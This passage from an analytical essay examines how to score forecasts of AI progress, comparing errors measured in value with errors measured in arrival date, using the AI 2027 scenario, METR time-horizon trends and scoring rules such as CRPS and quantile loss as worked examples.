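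The scenario's other benchmark forecast for mid-2025, 65% on the computer-use test OSWorld, has a similar problem. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on 3 October, but on a revised version of the test. The revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% and lowered OpenAI Operator's from 38% to 31%, so it isn't clear whether the new version is easier.

### Two trajectories for the time horizon

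The AI Futures Project compared growth in METR's time horizon at 80% success with two trajectories. The pace was 1.04 times that of a typical run of its April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was 0.66 times that of the curve on the graph the project originally shared, which contained a mistake. Both comparisons used the same measurements, but it was unclear which trajectory counted as the forecast.

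Both ratios are fair scores, 1.04 for the model and 0.66 for what readers saw at the time. The project says its newer model would have given a ratio between the two.

Trajectories can also share an endpoint but differ widely before they reach it. For the end of 2026, the typical run of the old model has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. A trajectory that the project built with the newer model to match the speed of *AI 2027* has a horizon of about one working year (2,000 hours), which is about four doublings longer. A scorer could find the same progress on pace with one trajectory and well behind the other.

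Progress no longer seems to be keeping pace even with the old model's typical run. METR's 50% horizon had reportedly reached about a working week by November 2026. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, as it was in 2025, it is 7 to 10 hours, around four doublings below three working weeks. This comparison is rough, but a ratio of 1.04 measured on the early part of an upward-bending curve is weak evidence about the steep part.

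### A starting point revised afterwards

The lowest ratio in February, 0.17, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In the scenario, this speedup reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Nobody can observe it directly, so the project had to estimate the actual figure as well as the forecast.

After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The *AI 2027* project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the scenario's start. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for April.

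Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by 20% at the start and 30% nine months later, but the true figures turn out to be 10% and 20%. The speedup grew by ten percentage points, as forecast. But the latest figure only matches the scenario's starting figure, so the world seems to have made no progress along the scenario's path, and the pace ratio is zero. If growth continues as forecast, the world stays nine months behind, and the ratio rises to 0.5 at 18 months from the start and 0.75 at three years, even though the speed of progress hasn't changed.

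When a writer reported that the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the figure was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. Kokotajlo said that the line had about the slope they expected but lay lower throughout. That is an error of level, so multiplying the rest of the timetable by a ratio is the wrong correction. Shifting it by a fixed delay would be better.

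By November 2026 the related figure for overall AI progress had moved ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Nineteen months after the scenario's publication, a five-month lead gives a pace ratio of about 1.26.

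Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A forecaster who applied the February ratio to this part of the scenario would have been badly wrong within a year.

The estimate behind this change is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7. If AI accounted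 for only half of the doubling, the factor would be 1.4, and the lead over the scenario would shrink or disappear.

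## When the two scores rank forecasting methods differently

Ranking forecasting methods by their past errors can give different results depending on whether the errors are measured in value or in time. The table compares misses on trends of different steepness. For benchmark scores, a doubling means a doubling of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so a rise from 50% to 67% counts as much as one from 80% to 89%. The date error is the value error, in doublings, times the forecast's own doubling time, which gives the error in the predicted date for the level actually reached.

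| Forecast | Doubling or halving time | Value error in doublings | Date error | Main source of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of US milk, five years ahead | 35 years | 0.09 either way | 38 months either way | Slope and later shocks |
| Cost of transistors, five years ahead | 17 months | 1.1 either way | 18 months either way | Slope and later shocks |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12 months | −2.8 | 35 months too late | Slope |
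| METR's time horizon, February 2026 | 7 months | −2.0 | 14 months too late | Slope |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | 7 months | −0.9 | 6 months too late | Starting level and slope |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 5 months | +0.7 | 3 months too early | Level |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 4 months | +1.0 | 4 months too early | Slope |
| Date of a 125-year time horizon | 4 months on the straight line | not yet known | curves 31 months apart | Curvature |

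Milk has the smallest value error in the table and the largest date error. MATH is near the top on both.

The last column matters for ranking because the number of months per doubling differs between forecasts only when their slopes differ. For the same error in doublings, the forecast with slower growth has a larger error in months.

### Too fast and too slow

Suppose the forecast and the actual trend are both straight lines on a logarithmic scale and start from the same point. Let $f$ be the forecast slope, $a$ the actual slope, and $r = f/a$. After a lead time $T$ the quantity has grown by $aT$ and the forecast by $fT$. As a share of actual growth, the value error is

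$$\frac{fT - aT}{aT} = r - 1.$$

The forecast line needs a time of $aT/f$, or $T/r$, to reach the level that the quantity reached at $T$. As a share of the time it really took, the date error is

$$\frac{T/r - T}{T} = \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The second result holds for any milestone, near or distant. The fraction $1/r$ is the pace ratio that the AI Futures Project used to grade its scenario.

| Forecast slope over actual slope | Relative value error | Relative date error |
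|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% too low | 300% too late |
| 0.5 | 50% too low | 100% too late |
| 0.8 | 20% too low | 25% too late |
| 1.25 | 25% too high | 20% too early |
| 2 | 100% too high | 50% too early |
| 4 | 300% too high | 75% too early |

The value score penalizes forecasts that are too fast more than those that are too slow, and the date score does the reverse. A forecast of no growth has a value error of only 100% but an infinite date error. A forecast of explosive growth can have an arbitrarily large value error, but its date error never exceeds 100%, because no milestone can arrive before the forecast origin.

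The absolute logarithm of $r$ is the same for forecasts that are too fast or too slow by the same factor. It's 0.69 for both a forecast at twice the actual pace and one at half the pace.

The seven-month trend for METR's time horizon shows how lopsided the date score can be. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the trend predicted 1.6 doublings by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The actual figure was 3.6, which brought the horizon to 12 hours, so $r$ was about 0.45. The trend's date for 12 hours was 14 months too late, although the horizon took only 11 months to get there. A forecaster who predicted 10,000 hours, or five working years, for the release date would have been only about eight months too early for 12 hours, and so would have beaten the trend on date. To beat it on value, the forecaster would have had to predict less than about 47 hours.

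### A reversal with two methods

The ranking can also flip when both forecasts are reasonable. Suppose a quantity doubles 6 times in 24 months, after method A forecast 7.5 doublings and method B forecast 4.8.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for month 24 | 7.5 doublings | 4.8 doublings |
| Value error | +1.5 doublings | −1.2 doublings |
| Forecast date for 6 doublings | month 19.2 | month 30 |
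| Date error | 4.8 months too early | 6 months too late |
| Slope ratio $r$ | 1.25 | 0.8 |

Method B has the smaller value error, and method A has the smaller date error. The absolute value of the logarithm of $r$ is 0.22 for both, so they tie on that score.

The slow method has a ratio $r_1$ below 1, and the fast method has a ratio $r_2$ above 1. The slow method has the smaller value error if $1 - r_1 < r_2 - 1$, which means the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is above 1. The fast method has the smaller date error if the average of $1/r_1$ and $1/r_2$ is above 1. The two scores rank the methods differently when both conditions hold. With B's forecast fixed at 4.8 doublings, this happens when A's forecast is between 7.2 and 8 doublings.

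The opposite reversal, in which the fast method wins on value and the slow one wins on date, can't occur. Both averages would have to be below 1, but the average of two positive numbers times the average of their inverses is always at least 1.

The reversal also requires scoring both methods on the same milestone. If each method's milestone is instead the level it forecast for month 24, A's 7.5 doublings arrive in month 30 and B's 4.8 arrive in month 19.2. A is then 6 months too early and B 4.8 months too late, so B has the smaller error on both scores. Each arrival-date error is now the value error divided by the actual trend's slope, and dividing both value errors by the same slope can't change their order. But someone who wants to know when AI will reach a particular level needs the methods compared on that level, not on two different ones.

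### Cautious methods and bold ones

A backtest averages many such errors, and which kind of method does best can depend on the score. Forecasters often damp a trend, meaning they assume it will slow down. Suppose a method's slope estimates are noisy but right on average, with half its forecasts at 0.5 times the actual pace and half at 1.5 times. We can compare this method with one version that cuts every slope by 20% and another that raises every slope by 20%.

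| Method | Slope ratios | Average value error | Average date error | Average size of $\ln r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes cut by 20% | 0.4 and 1.2 | 40% | 83% | 0.55 |
| Slopes as estimated | 0.5 and 1.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.55 |
| Slopes raised by 20% | 0.6 and 1.8 | 60% | 56% | 0.55 |

The damped method would rank first in a backtest on values, and the fastest method in one on dates. The logarithmic score can't distinguish between the two methods.

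This matters in practice for forecasts of AI timelines, because researchers may choose a method by one score and then use it for the task the other score measures. For example, Pimpale and colleagues ranked six methods by value error alone, then used the second-ranked method to forecast dates as late as January 2028.

### When the rankings must agree

For a single target, the two scores rank forecasts in the same order if the forecasts have equal slopes. This is the case, for example, when two forecasters extend METR's trend at the same pace but one starts from the latest model and the other from the fitted line. The rankings also agree if the forecasts share a starting point and are both too slow or both too fast, because moving $r$ further from 1 in either direction increases both errors.

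The two scores agree more generally when absolute errors are added up over a whole region of the graph instead of measured at one target. If you draw the forecast and the actual trend on squared paper and shade the space between them, counting the shaded squares column by column adds up the value errors, one for each date. Counting them row by row adds up the date errors, one for each level, and gives the same total because the squares are the same.

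De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, explain the corresponding result for probability distributions. A cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. The area between two CDFs is a standard measure of how far apart the distributions are, and one can calculate it from either the curves or their inverses. All CDFs rise from 0 to 1, so the region between them closes without a cutoff. Trend lines keep diverging, so the scorer has to decide where to cut the region off.

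The areas for methods A and B, in doublings times months, depend on that cut:

| Region | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The first 24 months, at any level | 18 | 14.4 |
| The first 6 doublings, at any date | 14.4 | 18 |
| The first 24 months and the first 6 doublings | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Summing value errors over 24 months measures the first region and favors B, while summing date errors over 6 doublings measures the second and favors A. The ranking still reverses after summing because the two sums cover different areas. In the third region, both sums count the same squares and the methods tie.

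If the corner of the rectangle lies on the actual line, the area is proportional to $1 - r$ for a forecast that is too slow and to $1 - 1/r$ for one that is too fast. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 therefore get the same score, and the area ranks straight forecasts in the same order as the absolute value of $\log r$.

### One surface of probabilities

The same argument works for forecasters who give probabilities instead of lines. A frontier never falls, so if it reaches level $c$ by date $t$, it is still at $c$ or higher on date $t$. Let $Y_t$ be the frontier's value at $t$, and let $T_c$ be the date on which it first reaches $c$. Then

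$$P(T_c \le t) = P(Y_t \ge c).$$

The single number $G(t,c)$ is therefore both a date forecast and a value forecast. Plotted over all dates and levels, $G$ forms a surface that rises as the date gets later and falls as the level gets higher.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a common way to score a whole distribution. For a forecast with cumulative distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$, it is

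$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, apply it to the date of an event, so $z$ runs over time. To score a value instead, $z$ runs over levels.

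Let $o(t,c)$ be 1 if the actual frontier had reached $c$ by $t$, and 0 if it hadn't. The two versions of the score are then

$$\text{date score for level } c = \int \big(G(t,c)-o(t,c)\big)^2\,dt,$$

$$\text{value score for date } t = \int \big(G(t,c)-o(t,c)\big)^2\,dc.$$

Both scores use the same kind of squared error, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question about whether the frontier had reached a given level by a given date. The value score takes these errors across levels at a fixed date, and the arrival-date score takes them across dates at a fixed level.

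Suppose a forecaster fills in a coarse grid with nine probabilities. The frontier then passes one doubling by month 4 and two by month 8, but hasn't reached three by month 12. Each cell gives the squared error, with the forecast probability in brackets.

| Level | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Sum for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 0.00 (0%) | 0.04 (20%) | 0.25 (50%) | 0.29 |
| 2 doublings | 0.04 (20%) | 0.25 (50%) | 0.04 (80%) | 0.33 |
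| 1 doubling | 0.16 (60%) | 0.01 (90%) | 0.00 (100%) | 0.17 |
| Sum for the date | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The sums on the right measure the errors in arrival dates, and those along the bottom measure the errors in values. Each set adds up to 0.79. A second forecaster with a lower total would win under either scoring method, provided that both methods used all nine cells.

If the forecaster is certain of a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, as *ForcingDAS* (2026) notes. Every probability is then 0 or 1, so the squared error is 1 between the forecast and actual lines and 0 elsewhere. The volume under the surface therefore equals the shaded area from before.

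The equation between dates and values fails for a series that can fall. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that separate forecasts for each date don't determine the probability that such a series has crossed a level. Suppose a price has a 50% chance of being below a target on each of two days. The chance that it is below the target on at least one of them is 50% if it is always below on both days or neither, 75% if the days are independent, and 100% if it is always below on exactly one. For the same reason, the solar price in the earlier example was more likely to have reached its target by a given date than to be below it on that date. A frontier never retreats, so its probability of having crossed a level by the later day is the same as its probability of being past that level on that day.

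### Medians convert, but means don't

The line where $G$ equals 50% on the surface of probabilities gives both the median value for every date and the median date for every level. The median is the best number to report under absolute error, so a forecaster who knows the right probabilities has the same best line under both scores. The reversals above arise between methods whose forecasts differ from that line.

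The mean arrival date differs from the date on which the mean frontier reaches the level. *From Boundary Crossing of Non-Random Functions to Boundary Crossing of Stochastic Processes* (2012) shows that, under certain conditions, the mean arrival date lies between the dates on which the mean frontier reaches half and twice the level. For a milestone 8 doublings away on a frontier that gains a doubling every four months on average, those two dates are 16 and 64 months away.

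A mean can still be a good forecast. In an example in the *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop* (2011), the mean arrival time of a set of simulated paths was a better forecast than their median arrival time or the arrival time of the average path. One example doesn't settle which is better in general, but it shows that a forecaster who wants a date from simulations should average the arrival dates rather than the paths.

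### What breaks the agreement

Scorers rarely add up a whole region of the grid. A forecast for one date is a single column, and a forecast for one milestone is a single row. The column and row share only one cell, so their scores need not agree.

The two scores also stop agreeing when the errors are squared, even over the same region. Suppose the frontier jumps by 4 doublings in month 12 and then stays level until scoring ends in month 24. Method C predicts the full jump three months late, while Method D predicts a jump of only 3 doublings in the right month.

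| | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Value errors | 4 doublings for 3 months | 1 doubling for 12 months |
| Date errors | 3 months for 4 doublings | 12 months for 1 doubling |
| Area | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of squared value errors | 48 | 12 |
| Sum of squared date errors | 36 | 144 |

The areas are equal, but D wins clearly on squared value errors and C on squared date errors. Squaring gives extra weight to long slices, and a slice that is long in one direction is short in the other. The root-mean-square errors in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues are of this kind. (The CRPS squares a difference in probability at each point before any adding up, so it doesn't have this problem.)

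AI progress comes in jumps, as with Google's Minerva on MATH, so the example is realistic.

Ending the scoring period earlier can also change a ranking. Taggart and colleagues simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products that last six months on average, along with two forecasters. The first knew a lot about each product but expected failures too late, and the second knew less but had no bias. When scoring stopped at six months, the first forecaster did better, with an average CRPS of 0.38 months against 0.44. When scoring stopped at twelve months, the second did slightly better, with 0.92 against 0.94. The first forecaster's bias hurt its score most at later dates, which the six-month period excluded.

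After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those products ranked the best-informed forecaster below one who had the same information but predicted failures too early. Any score that leaves out unresolved milestones is biased toward early predictions in the same way.

The remedy is to score every case and treat any date after the cut-off, forecast or actual, as the cut-off date. A line that never reaches the milestone then gets a finite error. Taggart and colleagues prove that this works for medians and other percentiles but that no such score exists for means. Two forecasts can be identical up to the cut-off and still have different means because they give different probabilities to later dates, which the scorer hasn't seen.

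The method was also tested on real forecasts of when an Australian river would reach flood level. It showed which of two forecasting systems was better, even though the river stayed below the minor flood level for the whole seven-day forecast in more than 81% of cases.

Finally, the two scores can rank methods differently when a scorer averages over several trends. For one trend, the average value error is the shaded area divided by the number of months, and the average date error is the same area divided by the number of doublings. A steep trend covers many doublings in a given time, so it counts more in an average of value errors and less in an average of date errors.

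DNA sequencing and primary aluminium, two of the technologies studied by Farmer and Lafond, are an example. With typical five-year misses, a method that halved the error for DNA sequencing would cut the two technologies' combined value error by 46% but their combined date error by only 10%. Halving the error for primary aluminium instead would cut the value error by 4% and the date error by 40%. Farmer and Lafond's scaling by noise avoids this problem for values. Dividing errors by the actual growth, or by the actual time taken, would also put trends of different steepness on one scale.

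### Choosing a score by use

A value score suits a plan tied to a date. Someone designing tests for next December's AI models needs to know how hard the tests should be. If the models turn out to be two doublings better than forecast, the tests will be too easy, however few months of progress those doublings represent. METR had a similar problem when models became too capable for its tasks. Budgets and laws that take effect on a fixed day also require a value forecast.

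The main objection to value scores is that they depend on the scale, so switching from points to log-odds can change which forecaster scores best. Value scores also penalize slow forecasts lightly. Someone who predicts no change can never be wrong by more than the change that occurs, which makes these scores poorly suited to testing whether forecasters saw rapid progress coming.

For a forecast of AI timelines, the date score measures what people want to know, which is when AI will be able to do some kind of work. An error of three years is the same size on any metric, so a scorer can compare errors on benchmarks with errors on revenue, as in the survey that Epoch AI analysed.

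The date score has its own bias, in favour of forecasts that are too fast, and the rival who predicted 10,000 hours is an extreme example. A cut-off reduces this bias by limiting the penalty for slow forecasts, but the penalty for an absurdly early date is still no more than the lead time. Requiring a forecast to date several milestones doesn't help if they are all close together. Scoring values as well gives better protection, because an explosive forecast scores very badly on values. Date scores also can't be calculated until the milestones arrive, and when the frontier moves in steps, they are sensitive to the exact milestone chosen.

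When there is no particular use in mind, the logarithm of $r$ is a fair way to compare the pace of straight-line forecasts. It also avoids a problem with averaging the pace ratios themselves, as the AI Futures Project did for its scenario. If one quantity moves at half the forecast pace and another at twice the pace, the ratios average 1.25, which makes progress look ahead of schedule, while their logarithms average zero. But the logarithm is undefined for a forecast of no growth, is unstable soon after the forecast origin, and counts an error in the starting level as an error of pace.

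A forecasting method can have smaller errors of the right kind and still lead to worse decisions. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested forecasts of how well 19 language models would perform, which a user could rely on to pick the best one. At monthly intervals, assuming that each model's latest result would persist gave smaller errors than using its historical average but led to worse choices of model. Much of the improvement was in errors common to all 19 models, and these don't change which model is forecast to perform best.

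The form of the forecast also matters. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed general-purpose forecasting models and found that two thirds produce either a single number or a simple distribution for each date. For a series that can fall, neither gives the probability of crossing a level without further assumptions. A set of simulated paths does, because one can count how many have crossed by each date.

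Someone who knows how harmful each kind of error is can weight the score accordingly. Suppose that for a safety team, each month a forecast is too late does nine times as much harm as each month it is too early. A penalty of 0.9 for each month too late and 0.1 for each month too early gives a quantile loss. The best date to report is then the 10th percentile of the arrival dates instead of the median. For the solar price target, that would have meant planning for arrival in 5.7 years instead of 10.
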